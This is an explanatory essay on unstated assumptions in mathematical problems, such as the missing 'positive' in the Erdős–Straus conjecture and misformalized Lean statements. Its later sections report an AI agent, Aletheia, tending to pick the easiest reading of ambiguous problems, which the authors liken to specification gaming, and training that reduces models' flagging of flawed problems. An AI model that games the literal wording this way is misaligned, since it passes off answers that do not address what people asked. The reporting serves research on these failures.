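# Unstated assumptions in mathematical problems, and AI models that solve the problem as worded

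## What a mathematical problem leaves unsaid

A mathematical problem usually leaves out conditions that its author expects readers to supply, such as that the numbers are positive, that n is large, or that degenerate cases do not count. Such a condition is an *unstated convention*. The *literal reading* of a problem is what its words and symbols mean with nothing added. The *intended reading* is the question the author meant, including whatever experts in the subject would take for granted. The difference began to matter in practice when people started giving open problems to AI models in bulk, because a model will often return a correct solution to the literal reading that does not answer the intended question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 open problems, and most of the valid solutions it returned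 solved only the literal reading.

### One missing word

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus posed in 1948, concerns unit fractions, meaning fractions with numerator 1. The conjecture is that for every integer $n \geq 2$ there are positive integers $x, y, z$ with

$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{z}.$$

For n = 5, for instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

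Now delete the word "positive". The denominators may be negative, so subtraction is allowed, and three identities cover every n:

- If n = 2m, then $\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{2m} + \frac{1}{2m}$.
- If n = 4k + 3 with k ≥ 0, then $\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{k+1} + \frac{1}{2(k+1)n} + \frac{1}{2(k+1)n}$.
- If n = 4k + 1 with k ≥ 1, then $\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{2k} + \frac{1}{2k} - \frac{1}{k(4k+1)}$.

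The identity with the minus sign holds because the two equal fractions add to 1/k, and 1/k − 1/(k(4k+1)) = 4k/(k(4k+1)) = 4/(4k+1). For example, when n = 5 and k = 1, 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/5 = 4/5. This proof is complete and easy enough to be a school exercise. It is also a *trivial solution*, meaning a valid solution that exists only because a condition is missing and that gives no information about the intended question.

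The identities for n = 2m and n = 4k + 3 use only plus signs, so they also hold under the intended reading, and *Exact Polynomial Families Solving the Erdos-Straus Equation* (2025) lists both cases as known. The only difficult case is n = 4k + 1, where the missing word allows a minus sign. Louis Mordell found further identities with positive terms, which leave only the n whose remainder on division by 840 is 1, 121, 169, 289, 361 or 529. Only prime n need checking, because multiplying every denominator in a solution for a prime p by k gives a solution for kp. Mihnea and Dumitru (2025), in *Further verification and empirical evidence for the Erdős-Straus conjecture*, combined these facts with a longer list of solved remainders and confirmed the conjecture up to $10^{18}$ in about two weeks of computing.

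Unlike the version of the problem that takes three lines to solve, the other has been open for 78 years. In the newest theorem, from *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets...*, Trybushnyi (2026) proved that for large N at most $N\exp(-c(\log N)^{3/4})$ of the integers up to N can be exceptions, where c is a positive constant. Robert Vaughan's 1970 bound had the exponent 2/3 in place of 3/4. The new bound makes exceptions rarer but does not exclude them all, as Weisstein points out in *Erdős-Straus Conjecture*. *A solution to the Straus-Erdős conjecture* (2026), a preprint from February, offers a proof, but Trybushnyi's paper, from November, still treats the statement as a conjecture.

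An omission can also turn a plausible conjecture into a false one. The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that 4/n is a sum of three positive unit fractions for every integer n ≥ 2. Without the condition n ≥ 2, it fails at n = 1, because three unit fractions add up to at most 3. Andrzej Schinzel generalized the conjecture to every numerator m of at least 4, proposing that m/n is a sum of three positive unit fractions once n is large enough. Without "once n is large enough", any n below m/3 is a counterexample. Excluding only those values of n would not be enough, since Pomerance and Weingartner (2025) proved in *Exceptions to the Erdős–Straus–Schinzel conjecture* that the threshold, if it exists, must be at least $\exp(m^{1/3+o(1)})$, roughly the exponential of the cube root of m.

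Other changes of wording are harmless. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242*, a version of the conjecture written for computer checking, requires three different denominators and starts at n = 3, because the only solution for n = 2 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2. From n = 3 on, any solution with repeated fractions can be converted into one without, so the two versions are equivalent. Telling a harmless change from one that breaks the problem requires working out what each change does, because the wording alone doesn't show it.

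### Why authors leave conditions out

Real statements of the Erdős–Straus conjecture also omit the word "positive". Schuh (2024), in *Unique polynomial solution of m/n=1/x+1/y+1/z for n≡b mod a if (a,m)=1*, introduced it and Wacław Sierpiński's conjecture about 5/n as the claim that the equation "has integer solutions x, y, z" for every n ≥ 2, and added that neither has a valid proof. Both conjectures are unproved for positive integers, but the claim as worded allows negative integers and can be proved. (For 5/n with n ≥ 3, writing n = 5k + r with r between −2 and 2 gives 5/n = 1/k − r/(kn), which can be split into three unit fractions; for n = 2, 5/2 = 1 + 1 + 1/2.) Schuh's proofs assume positive values, so the author clearly meant the positive version. Pegg (2013), in *Unsolved Conjectures about Egyptian Fractions*, likewise wrote of "a solution over integers".

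The same thing happened on the Open Problem Garden, a public website of unsolved problems. ACW (2012) posted the problem there in February 2012 as *Erdős–Straus conjecture*. More than sixteen months later a reader, cpbm (2013), commented in *Further restriction* that x, y and z had to be positive "for this to be challenging (and open)", and received the reply "Done. Thank you."

Part of the explanation is vocabulary. Sums of unit fractions go back to ancient Egypt, where scribes added them and did not subtract, and mathematicians still call them Egyptian fractions. A number theorist who reads "unit fractions" therefore assumes that every term is positive, even if the problem says only "integers". Authors also write for colleagues, who would find a statement that spelled out every convention long and tiresome.

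Expert readers probably overlook the gap for a related reason: they recognize the problem instead of parsing it. Someone who already knows the Erdős–Straus conjecture does not look for solutions to the sentence as written. An expert who did stumble on the identity with the minus sign would assume they had misread something, because a famous problem from 1948 would not be solvable in three lines of algebra. An obscure problem has no reputation to prompt that suspicion, so an omission in its wording can go unnoticed for decades.

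### Three ways of marking a model's mathematics

The cheapest way to mark a model's answer is against an *answer key*, the expected final answer, which the author of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) fixes in advance. Nobody has to read the reasoning. The weakness is that the key holds the author's reading while the model sees only the wording. Suppose a question asks: in how many ways is 4/5 a sum 1/x + 1/y + 1/z with x, y and z integers, ignoring order? An author who has positive integers in mind will put 2 in the key, for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20 and 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10. The correct answer to the question as worded is 7, because there are five more:

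- 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/5
- 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30
- 1 − 1/4 + 1/20
- 1 − 1/6 − 1/30
- 1 − 1/10 − 1/10

A model that answers 7 gets no credit, even though 7 is right under a fair reading. This grading error is a *false negative*. A *false positive* occurs when a model gets credit for an answer that does not solve the intended problem.

Questions that ask for a proof need a different method, traditionally having a mathematician read the proof. A grader who knows the intended question can notice when a proof answers a different one, but such graders are few and the work is slow. Feng and colleagues could not have people read the output on all 700 problems, so they first filtered it with an AI verifier. Most of the mathematicians who first reviewed the remaining solutions were not specialists in the relevant areas. The last step was the longest and hardest, because the team had to find out whether each surviving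 solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

The remaining method is to have a computer check the proof. *Lean* is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs so that a program can verify them. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems graded this way, acknowledges that Lean itself may have bugs but says that wrongly accepted proofs should be exceedingly rare. Writing a proof in Lean can, however, take a lot of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in the plane, in an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's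 library did not yet contain.

Lean's kernel can make it nearly certain that a proof is valid, but it cannot check whether the formal statement is *faithful*, that is, whether it captures the intended reading. For Trybushnyi's paper, the kernel checked all the proofs. Trybushnyi then restated the main theorems in a separate audit file, using only definitions from Lean's standard mathematical library, and compared those statements with the ones in the paper, which no program could do. Google DeepMind's Lean version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture includes the full positivity condition, as 1 ≤ x. If a Lean statement required only three nonzero integers, the identities above would prove it, and Lean would be right to accept the proof, even though the statement would not be the intended one. This kind of error is called a *misformalization*.

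### The Erdős Problems website

Many of the open problems that people give to AI models come from a single collection, the problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. He posed them in letters and in his more than 1,500 papers, and Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, describe them as "scattered across many disorganized sources". Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to gather them in 2023, at first for his own use, and put a couple of hundred on a website, erdosproblems.com. On 17 October 2026, the site's database contained 1,221 problems, 645 of them still open (*Erdős problems in the AI era*). The Erdős–Straus conjecture is number 242.

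Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom worked out what the most sensible version would be, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In the site's FAQ, Bloom says he also reworded statements he found hard to understand or needlessly long, choosing the version he thought most elegant, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. Such rewording helps human readers, but it risks removing a seemingly unnecessary clause that rules out a trivial solution.

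An editor cannot fill some gaps in a problem's wording. In Problem 872, two players take turns choosing integers from 2 to n, and no chosen number may divide another. One player wants a long game and the other a short one, and the question is how long the game must last. Erdős never specified who moves first. The entry on Erdős Problems includes a note that he left this out and that the answer may depend on it.

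The collection also includes problems that Erdős did not invent but liked and repeated. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper behind Epoch AI's benchmark, lists six of these among its 68 problems. Such a problem may have passed from its first author to Erdős, then to Bloom, then to whoever wrote the Lean version, and a condition can be lost at any step. Feng and colleagues traced some faulty statements to the website and others to Erdős's own papers. More often, though, Bloom's site defined certain technical terms, but nobody had passed those definitions on to the team's agent.

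### Wrong proofs and old solutions

A wrong proof and a trivial solution both leave the intended question open, but only the wrong proof contains an error that a careful reader can locate. A grader who only looks for mistakes will therefore pass a trivial solution. The same text can be either one, depending on the problem it is meant to answer. The three identities are a wrong proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, because of the minus sign, but they are a correct answer to the version with "integers".

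It also differs from a correct solution that someone had already published. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, which they believed no human had solved. Quanta Magazine reports that a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, so the AI-generated proof was not the first. This happens often with Erdős problems, because "open" on Bloom's site means only that he knows of no solution. He tells visitors to search the literature before they put in much effort. Finding old solutions is also useful. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved, and Scientific American described most of the early AI help with Erdős problems as an enhanced form of literature search.

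Feng and colleagues call an answer *technically correct* if it is right under some reading of the problem, and *meaningfully correct* if it is right under the intended one. Neither term depends on whether the answer is new, so an answer that a model took from a 1977 paper can be meaningfully correct, while a new proof about negative denominators cannot.

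## Finding the unstated assumptions in a problem

Authors repeatedly leave out the same few kinds of condition, so anyone about to give a problem to a model can check for them. It helps to learn these first, and then to deliberately look for loopholes in the wording, as a solver who ignored the author's intentions would.

### What authors tend to leave out

The first thing to check is the domain of each variable, meaning the set of values it may take. The Erdős–Straus conjecture becomes easy to prove if x, y and z in $4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z$ can be any nonzero integers instead of positive integers. "Natural numbers" is ambiguous, because mathematicians disagree on whether 0 is one of them. Fermat's Last Theorem is often stated as "$x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solution in natural numbers when n is at least 3." Worded this way, it is false if 0 counts as a natural number, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$.

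Whether a reader counts 0 as a natural number depends partly on where they went to school. In England, AQA's *A-level Further Mathematics 7367* (2017), an exam board's syllabus, defines the natural numbers as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and AQA's *Appendix A* requires students to know the notation "without need for further explanation". Lancaster University teaches the same definition. The international standard for mathematical notation, ISO 80000-2, starts the natural numbers at 0, as do Lean and the textbooks of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians. The word "positive" can also cause confusion in translation, because in Bourbaki's French a *nombre positif* may be zero, and a number greater than zero is *strictement positif*. Writing "integers n ≥ 1" avoids both ambiguities.

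Authors also leave out how large a number has to be. The statement "$2^n$ is greater than $n^{10}$" is true from n = 59 on and false for every n from 2 to 58, but a mathematician comparing rates of growth would accept it. The omission is often harmless. In *The design of mathematical language*, Avigad (2023) quotes a textbook version of the prime number theorem: the number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, tends to 1 as x grows. The expression is undefined at x = 1, where ln x is 0, but this doesn't affect the theorem because the limit depends only on large x.

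The author may intend other parameters to be small without saying so. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that, for some c > 0, there is a prime between n and $n + n^c$ for every n ≥ 2. The author presumably wanted c well below 1, but c = 1 satisfies the wording, and that case is Bertrand's postulate, which Pafnuty Chebyshev proved around 1850. Erdős's Problem 728 lacked a similar condition, that ε be small, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's collection of research problems written in Lean.

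Similar trouble comes from degenerate or repeated objects, such as triangles with no area, sequences that never change, or one number used twice. Pierre de Fermat said that no four perfect squares are in arithmetic progression (evenly spaced), and Leonhard Euler proved it, but both meant four different squares. If a problem asks whether four perfect squares can be in arithmetic progression without saying they must be different, the answer is yes, because 1, 1, 1, 1 is a progression with spacing 0.

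An assumption can go unstated when a word has several accepted meanings. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A subgraph keeps some of the vertices and some of the edges between them, while an *induced* subgraph keeps every edge between the vertices it keeps. In Problem 128, Erdős asked whether a graph must contain a triangle if all its large induced subgraphs have many edges. Bloom's website at first omitted "induced". A subgraph can have no edges, so no graph meets the condition under that wording, and the claim is true only because it applies to no graph.

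Definitions also change over time. *Problems 66 and 67 on sums of residue classes and primes* (2025) recounts that Goldbach's conjecture goes back to letters that Christian Goldbach and Euler exchanged in 1742, when 1 still counted as a prime. That made 2 = 1 + 1 a sum of two primes, whereas the modern conjecture starts at 4. Avigad points out that the smallest number for Euclid was 2, because a number had to be a multitude and a single object was not enough.

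### The tests, cheapest first

The first step is to substitute awkward values, such as 0, 1 and a negative number for each variable, the empty set and a one-element set for each set, and both ends of the range for each parameter. Objects with different names can also be set equal to each other. If the problem becomes obviously true, obviously false or meaningless, a condition is missing, though the omission may be harmless.

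Péter Frankl's union-closed sets conjecture concerns finite families of finite sets in which the union of any two members is also a member. It states that in any such family, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. The family whose only member is the empty set is a counterexample to this wording, because it satisfies the condition but its one set contains no elements, so careful authors exclude it.

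As worded, Erdős's Problem 978 is trivial for polynomials of the lowest degree it covers. It asks whether, for infinitely many n, the value f(n) of a polynomial f of degree k is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. When k = 3, that power is 1, so f(n) must have no prime factors for infinitely many n. Only 1 and −1 have no prime factors, and a cubic polynomial takes those two values at most six times in total. The corrected problem requires k to be more than 3 and not a power of two. It also excludes any f whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of one prime. *Formal Conjectures* credits the corrections to repeated attempts to write the problem in Lean.

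The next test is to look for an easy solution to the problem as worded. If a few lines settle a problem known to be hard, the wording is the first thing to check. The Google DeepMind project routinely runs automated provers on its statements, trying both to prove and to disprove them, and most of what the provers find turns out to be faulty statements. The project also checks wordings against easy special cases with known answers, since a wrong answer there means that some definition in the draft is wrong. Someone without Lean can do much the same by hand, or by asking a model for the shortest solution it can find to the draft.

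Comparing the wording with the original source takes longer, but it can show the author's own version of a condition. Problem 918, for example, is about infinite graphs. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ stand for the three smallest infinite sizes, and the *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colors needed to color its vertices so that every edge joins two different colors. The problem was whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number ℵ₀.

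As worded, that is impossible for a trivial reason. If ℵ₀ colors are enough for some ℵ₁ vertices, then ℵ₁ of those vertices must share a color. No edges join them, so they form a subgraph that needs only one color, not ℵ₀. The intended condition was "at most ℵ₀", as Erdős and András Hajnal had written in 1968, but Erdős left out "at most" in a 1969 paper. An author's later papers may drop or add a condition when they repeat a problem, so reading only one of them is risky. Erdős's 1993 paper likewise included the word "induced" in its statement of Problem 128.

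The last test is to ask what the author wanted to learn. Partial results are the best clue, because a reading that makes them pointless is unlikely to be intended. For example, the Erdős–Straus conjecture has been checked up to $10^{18}$, which would be pointless if negative fractions were allowed. Remarks about why the problem matters, which cases are known, and what answer the author expects also help.

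A repair can leave a gap or open a new one, so the corrected wording should go through the same tests.

### Ben Green's problem 58

Ben Green, a number theorist at Oxford, keeps a list of open problems. Problem 58, as worded in Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 58*, is whether A + B must contain a composite number when A and B are subsets of {1, ..., N} with at least $N^{0.49}$ elements each. Here A + B is the set of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B.

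When N = 1, the only nonempty subset is {1}, and it is large enough because $1^{0.49} = 1$. With A = B = {1}, the only sum is 2, which is prime. The answer to the question as worded is therefore no, but we learn nothing about number theory from this case.

Requiring N ≥ 2, the obvious repair, does not work. At N = 4 the threshold is $4^{0.49}$, about 1.97, so two elements are enough. The sums of elements from A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4} are 3, 5 and 7, all prime.

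Both counterexamples take one line, which is suspicious for a problem on a list like Green's. A threshold of $N^{0.49}$ describes how fast the sets grow with N, and a growth rate means little at N = 1 or N = 4, so the intended question is whether A + B must contain a composite number *for all sufficiently large N*. *Formal Conjectures* classifies the missing condition as an implicit convention, a category in its taxonomy of faulty formal statements. The project has changed its Lean version from "every N ≥ 1" to "all sufficiently large N".

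The change also means that a solver who thinks the answer is no has to produce suitable pairs of sets for infinitely many N, whereas a single pair used to be enough. It would help to state this in the problem.

### An equation with an 80-digit answer

The other example is the equation

$$\frac{x}{y+z} + \frac{y}{z+x} + \frac{z}{x+y} = 4.$$

The equation has the integer solution (11, 4, −1), since 11/3 + 4/10 − 1/15 = 4, and a computer that tries small numbers of both signs finds it at once. Bremner and Macleod (2014) showed in *An unusual cubic representation problem* that the smallest solution in positive integers is about $10^{80}$ in size. Its three numbers have 79, 80 and 81 digits, according to Bremner and Macleod (2025) in *Corrigendum*, which corrects some other entries in their table. They also mention that the equation had become an internet meme, with an apple, a banana and a pineapple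 in place of the letters.

The two answers are related. Multiplying out the denominators gives a type of cubic curve called an elliptic curve. To add two points on such a curve, draw the line through them; the third place where it meets the curve determines their sum. If both points have rational coordinates, so does the sum. Bremner and Macleod start from the point for (11, 4, −1) and keep adding it to itself. The ninth multiple is the first that gives three positive numbers. The number of digits grows roughly with the square of the multiple, so the numbers are enormous by then.

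So (11, 4, −1) is not quite a trivial solution in the sense used here, because it is the starting point for finding the positive one. With other numbers on the right-hand side, omitting the requirement that solutions be positive can change whether a solution exists. For 19, there are integer solutions but no positive ones. The same is true for some even numbers, such as 40 and 44, and Bremner and Macleod proved that no odd number has a positive solution.

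Multiplying out the denominators also introduces false solutions. For example, x = 1, y = −1, z = 0 satisfies the multiplied-out equation whatever number is on the right-hand side of the original, but substituting these values into the original means dividing by zero. Anyone who poses the multiplied-out version has to exclude such solutions explicitly.

Substituting negative numbers is enough to show that the word "positive" is missing. The source does not settle which reading is intended, because Bremner and Macleod deliberately look for three integers and treat positive solutions as a further question. Whether to add "positive" depends on what the person posing the problem wants to learn. The word is needed to test whether a model can work with elliptic curves, but "integers" is enough to test whether it can write a short search program.

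### Why readers can supply what authors omit

A driver who has run out of petrol and is told "there is a garage round the corner" assumes that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, although nobody said so. The British philosopher Paul Grice used this example in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which explains how hearers work out what a speaker means from what the speaker says. Grice started from the idea that people in conversation cooperate, so hearers expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say enough but not too much. If the words alone would fall short of this, hearers look for an assumption that would make the remark cooperative, and conclude that the speaker meant that assumption too. Grice called such a conclusion an *implicature*.

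For example, the person who posed the fruit equation presents it as very hard, but a quick search would solve it if negative numbers were allowed. The poser knows that readers can see this and has said nothing to suggest that negative numbers count, so the poser means positive numbers. A solver can make this inference deliberately by looking for an easy solution or by asking what the poser wanted to learn.

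On Grice's account, a speaker can cancel an implicature, so adding "negative values are allowed" is enough to restore the literal reading. Hearers also expect a speaker to say enough, so a partial list of conditions misleads, and an author who states some conditions has to state them all. For example, a problem that specifies "positive integers x and y and an integer z" suggests that z may be negative.

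The inference also depends on a belief about the poser's purpose, which the solver can't get from the wording alone. On a school worksheet about fractions, (11, 4, −1) would be an acceptable answer to the same equation.

The linguist Mohan Ganesalingam analyzed the language of mathematics textbooks in a 2013 book. According to Aberdein's review of the book, *The Language of Mathematics*, Ganesalingam concluded that readers can resolve ambiguity only if they know the *type* of each object, such as a number, a group or an element of a group. Avigad gives the example of $x^y$, which is a power if x and y are numbers but may denote another operation, conjugation, in a group. However, types do not help readers supply a missing "positive", because 5 and −5 are both numbers.

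Ganesalingam's idea of *reanalysis*, in which notation stays the same while its domain grows, is more useful here. A student first meets $x^n$ with n equal to 2 or 3, then learns that n can be any natural number, then any integer, then any fraction. An author and a reader can therefore have different domains in mind without either noticing. According to Avigad, mathematicians generally start from the broadest domain in which an expression makes sense and narrow it when the circumstances call for it. A reader who does this with the Erdős–Straus conjecture will at first take "integers" to include negative ones, and will exclude them only if they know the circumstances.

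Ganesalingam deliberately limited the book to statements about mathematical objects and their properties. It excludes an author's remarks about the context, value or interest of a result, because analyzing them would require a theory of natural language as a whole. Readers need those remarks to work out what the author wanted to learn.

Researchers in linguistics and cognitive science have since argued that the mathematics also carries implicatures. In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) call this the Communicative Math Hypothesis. They argue that because people write mathematics for other people, readers bring conventions and inferences to it that go beyond the symbols. For example, writing 3x + 9 instead of 3(x + 3) conveys something to the reader, even though the two are equal.

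Boguraev and colleagues draw part of their evidence from an earlier study by Mirin and Dawkins, who showed expert mathematicians familiar rules and proofs with the equations in an unnatural order and recorded whether anything struck them as wrong. Some of the reactions were to notation, such as surprise at seeing the product rule of calculus written with f and g instead of f(x) and g(x). Boguraev and colleagues also ran experiments on language models, which showed similar preferences.

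These experiments are good evidence that experts read more into an equation than its logical content. They are weaker evidence about missing conditions, because they varied order, wording and notation but never removed a hypothesis. The argument that readers supply "positive" or "for large n" in the same way relies on Grice's reasoning and on examples like those above.

### Where the tests fail

Some problems are easy and correctly stated. An obscure question may have stayed open only because nobody spent an afternoon on it, and a famous one may have a short answer that is very hard to find. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, that a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials if a certain determinant built from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a three-dimensional counterexample that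 Levent Alpöge had found with the AI model Claude Fable, noting in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify.

The wording of the 1939 question was sound, even though such a quick answer to an old question looks like a sign of faulty wording. The Google DeepMind collection already contained a Lean version of the conjecture, and a formal proof based on that version confirmed the result. The Lean version was written before anyone knew of the counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the answer.

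When no such earlier statement exists, a simpler check is to add the condition that seems to be missing and see whether the solution still works. The three-line proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture fails once the denominators are required to be positive. If a short solution still works under every plausible extra condition, it probably doesn't depend on a missing assumption.

The tests can also miss a real gap, because a problem may stay hard after losing a condition. If the right-hand side of the fruit equation is 616, even the smallest solution in integers of either sign has hundreds of digits, judging by the size of the curve's basic point, which Bremner and Macleod computed. Someone who tried small negative numbers would find no solution and might conclude that the problem could say "integers" without "positive".

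Sometimes a problem has no intended reading to recover. Erdős may never have decided who moves first in the game of Problem 872, so whoever poses it has to choose who does and state the choice.

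## Why models answer the problem as worded, and what to tell them

A model could solve the literal reading of a problem for four reasons. The prompt may lack the author's definitions, training and checking may reward any valid answer, a search for a proof may reach the easier reading first, or the model may fail to work out what the author wanted to learn. Researchers have tested the effect of training and how models handle unstated conditions, though mostly with school problems and everyday questions. The evidence on missing definitions and easier readings is what mathematicians noticed in one agent's output.

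### Definitions missing from the prompt

Most of the misreadings in the Erdős study arose because the team's agent, Aletheia, had not received the definitions on Bloom's website. For example, Feng and colleagues found that it confused additive with Dirichlet convolution. A convolution combines two functions f and g on the positive integers into a new one whose value at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over certain pairs (a, b). Additive convolution uses the pairs with a + b = n, and Dirichlet convolution uses those with ab = n. If f and g both equal 1 at primes and 0 elsewhere, then at n = 6 the additive convolution is 1, from 3 + 3, and the Dirichlet convolution is 2, from 2 × 3 and 3 × 2. A result about one kind generally does not carry over to the other.

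The agent also mixed up strong and weak completeness. Usage varies, but under one convention a sequence is strongly complete if every positive integer is a sum of distinct terms, and weakly complete if every sufficiently large integer is. The squares are only weakly complete, since 2 is not a sum of distinct squares but every integer above 128 is.

A mathematician who had never seen the website could make the same mistakes. Still, experts made this diagnosis by examining the solutions afterwards. Researchers could test it directly by rerunning the same problems with the definitions in the prompt and counting the remaining misreadings.

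### Training rewards and checkers

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training rewards the attempts that reach the correct final answer, which makes similar attempts more likely. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for questioning the problem.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, measured how training a model only on solvable problems affects its handling of flawed ones. Their benchmark has 274 problems with a missing or conflicting condition. A response scores highest if it asks for the missing fact, less if it gives a formula containing the unknown, less again if it declines to answer, and lowest if it makes up a value without saying so. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 improved from 37% to 65% accuracy on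 a set of competition problems, but its score on the flawed problems fell from 22.81 to 8.66. A larger Qwen3 model's score on the flawed problems fell from 29.20 to 5.29.

Shi, Zhao and Song likewise found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that standard training could cut refusals of unanswerable problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored the refusals.

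The effect isn't uniform. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, the same training raised a Llama model's score on the flawed problems from 3.28 to 6.18. The smaller Qwen3 model also improved slightly on two other sets of unanswerable problems, from 72.57 to 74.11 and from 45.77 to 52.11, when they counted only whether it declined to answer. Those gains are hard to reconcile with the fall in its main score, so the size of the damage depends on what is measured. A different reward more clearly changes the behavior. When about 30% of the training problems had missing conditions and the reward was for asking about them, the same Qwen3 model scored 51.73 and lost almost nothing on competition problems.

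All of this is indirect evidence about trivial solutions, because a problem with a missing fact has no single answer. The Erdős–Straus equation with "integers" in place of "positive integers" does have a valid solution, and an automatic grader that checked proofs would reward it. It is reasonable to infer that such rewards teach models to settle for the literal reading, but these experiments did not test that.

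The same goes for the checker inside an agent. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent with separate parts that generate, verify and revise solutions until the verifier approves one or the attempts run out. A verifier given only the problem's wording has no grounds for rejecting a valid proof of the literal reading.

### The easier reading

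The same paper reports that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that nobody intended it. Feng and colleagues compare this to specification gaming, the machine-learning term for when a system meets its objective as literally stated but doesn't achieve the intended purpose.

The agent would not need a preference for easy readings to behave this way. Suppose that it tries several readings and stops at the first proof its verifier accepts. If one reading takes three lines and the other has resisted mathematicians for decades, it will nearly always stop at the easy one. (Easy readings would also dominate the valid solutions if the agent picked its readings at random, since hard readings rarely produce a valid proof.)

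A result from FirstProof shows that wording alone does not determine how a model reads a problem. FirstProof is a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models, received the unaltered problem statements. On Problem 5, experts judged one version's solution correct and marked the other "Misinterpreted". This does not show that the mistaken reading was easier. Testing that would require pairs of ambiguous problems that differ only in the difficulty of the unintended reading.

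### Conditions that models know but do not apply

Experts fill gaps by working out what the author wanted, as Grice's account of conversation would predict. Experiments by Boguraev and colleagues count against the idea that models cannot do this because they treat mathematics as bare symbols. They had GPT-4o write a word problem for each of two arrangements of the same equation, then recover the equation from each word problem. Over five sets of 200 pairs, it returned the original arrangement 52% of the time and the reverse arrangement 0.2% of the time. The word problems evidently preserved something about how the equation had been written.

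In their other experiment, the researchers took ten rules and proofs from Mirin and Dawkins's study of mathematicians, put the expressions in every possible order, and measured the probability that four small open models assigned to each version. In nine of the ten cases, the models clearly favored the order that mathematicians use. The preference mostly persisted when the researchers reworded the text and replaced the variables with emojis, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of it. Models do learn the habits of mathematical writing, but the best evidence on whether they supply unstated conditions comes from outside mathematics.

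In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, even though the car had to be there, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of such questions, models averaged 40% on the ones with an unstated physical requirement. According to the paper, models have the knowledge that a car wash needs a car but fail to use it, because walking is the usual answer for short distances. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the explicit number, which draws attention away from the unstated requirement.

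Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Model Says Walk* that such tests are flawed because a model that always recommends driving also gets the car wash question right. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. An unstated condition rules out the obvious choice in one version but doesn't apply in the other. For example, one version is about moving a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the other is about moving a lamp. Human raters confirmed that the change reversed the right answer, and ten models answered each version seven times.

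All ten models applied conditions that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught every hidden condition, but it acted as if the condition held in 18% of its answers to the versions without it, compared with 10% for the human raters. GPT-5.4 missed 8% of the real conditions and applied 31% of the absent ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart as well as the raters did. Questions like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. On average, the models caught the condition in 73% of those cases, and GPT-5.4 caught it in 47%.

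The team also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven open models. As distance grew, the preference for walking fell along a curve of nearly the same shape whether the errand was washing the car or buying a coffee. Needing the car only shifted the curve toward driving. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. If they had treated the car as a requirement, they would have recommended driving at every distance. Instead, they treated it as one consideration among several that a strong enough cue could outweigh.

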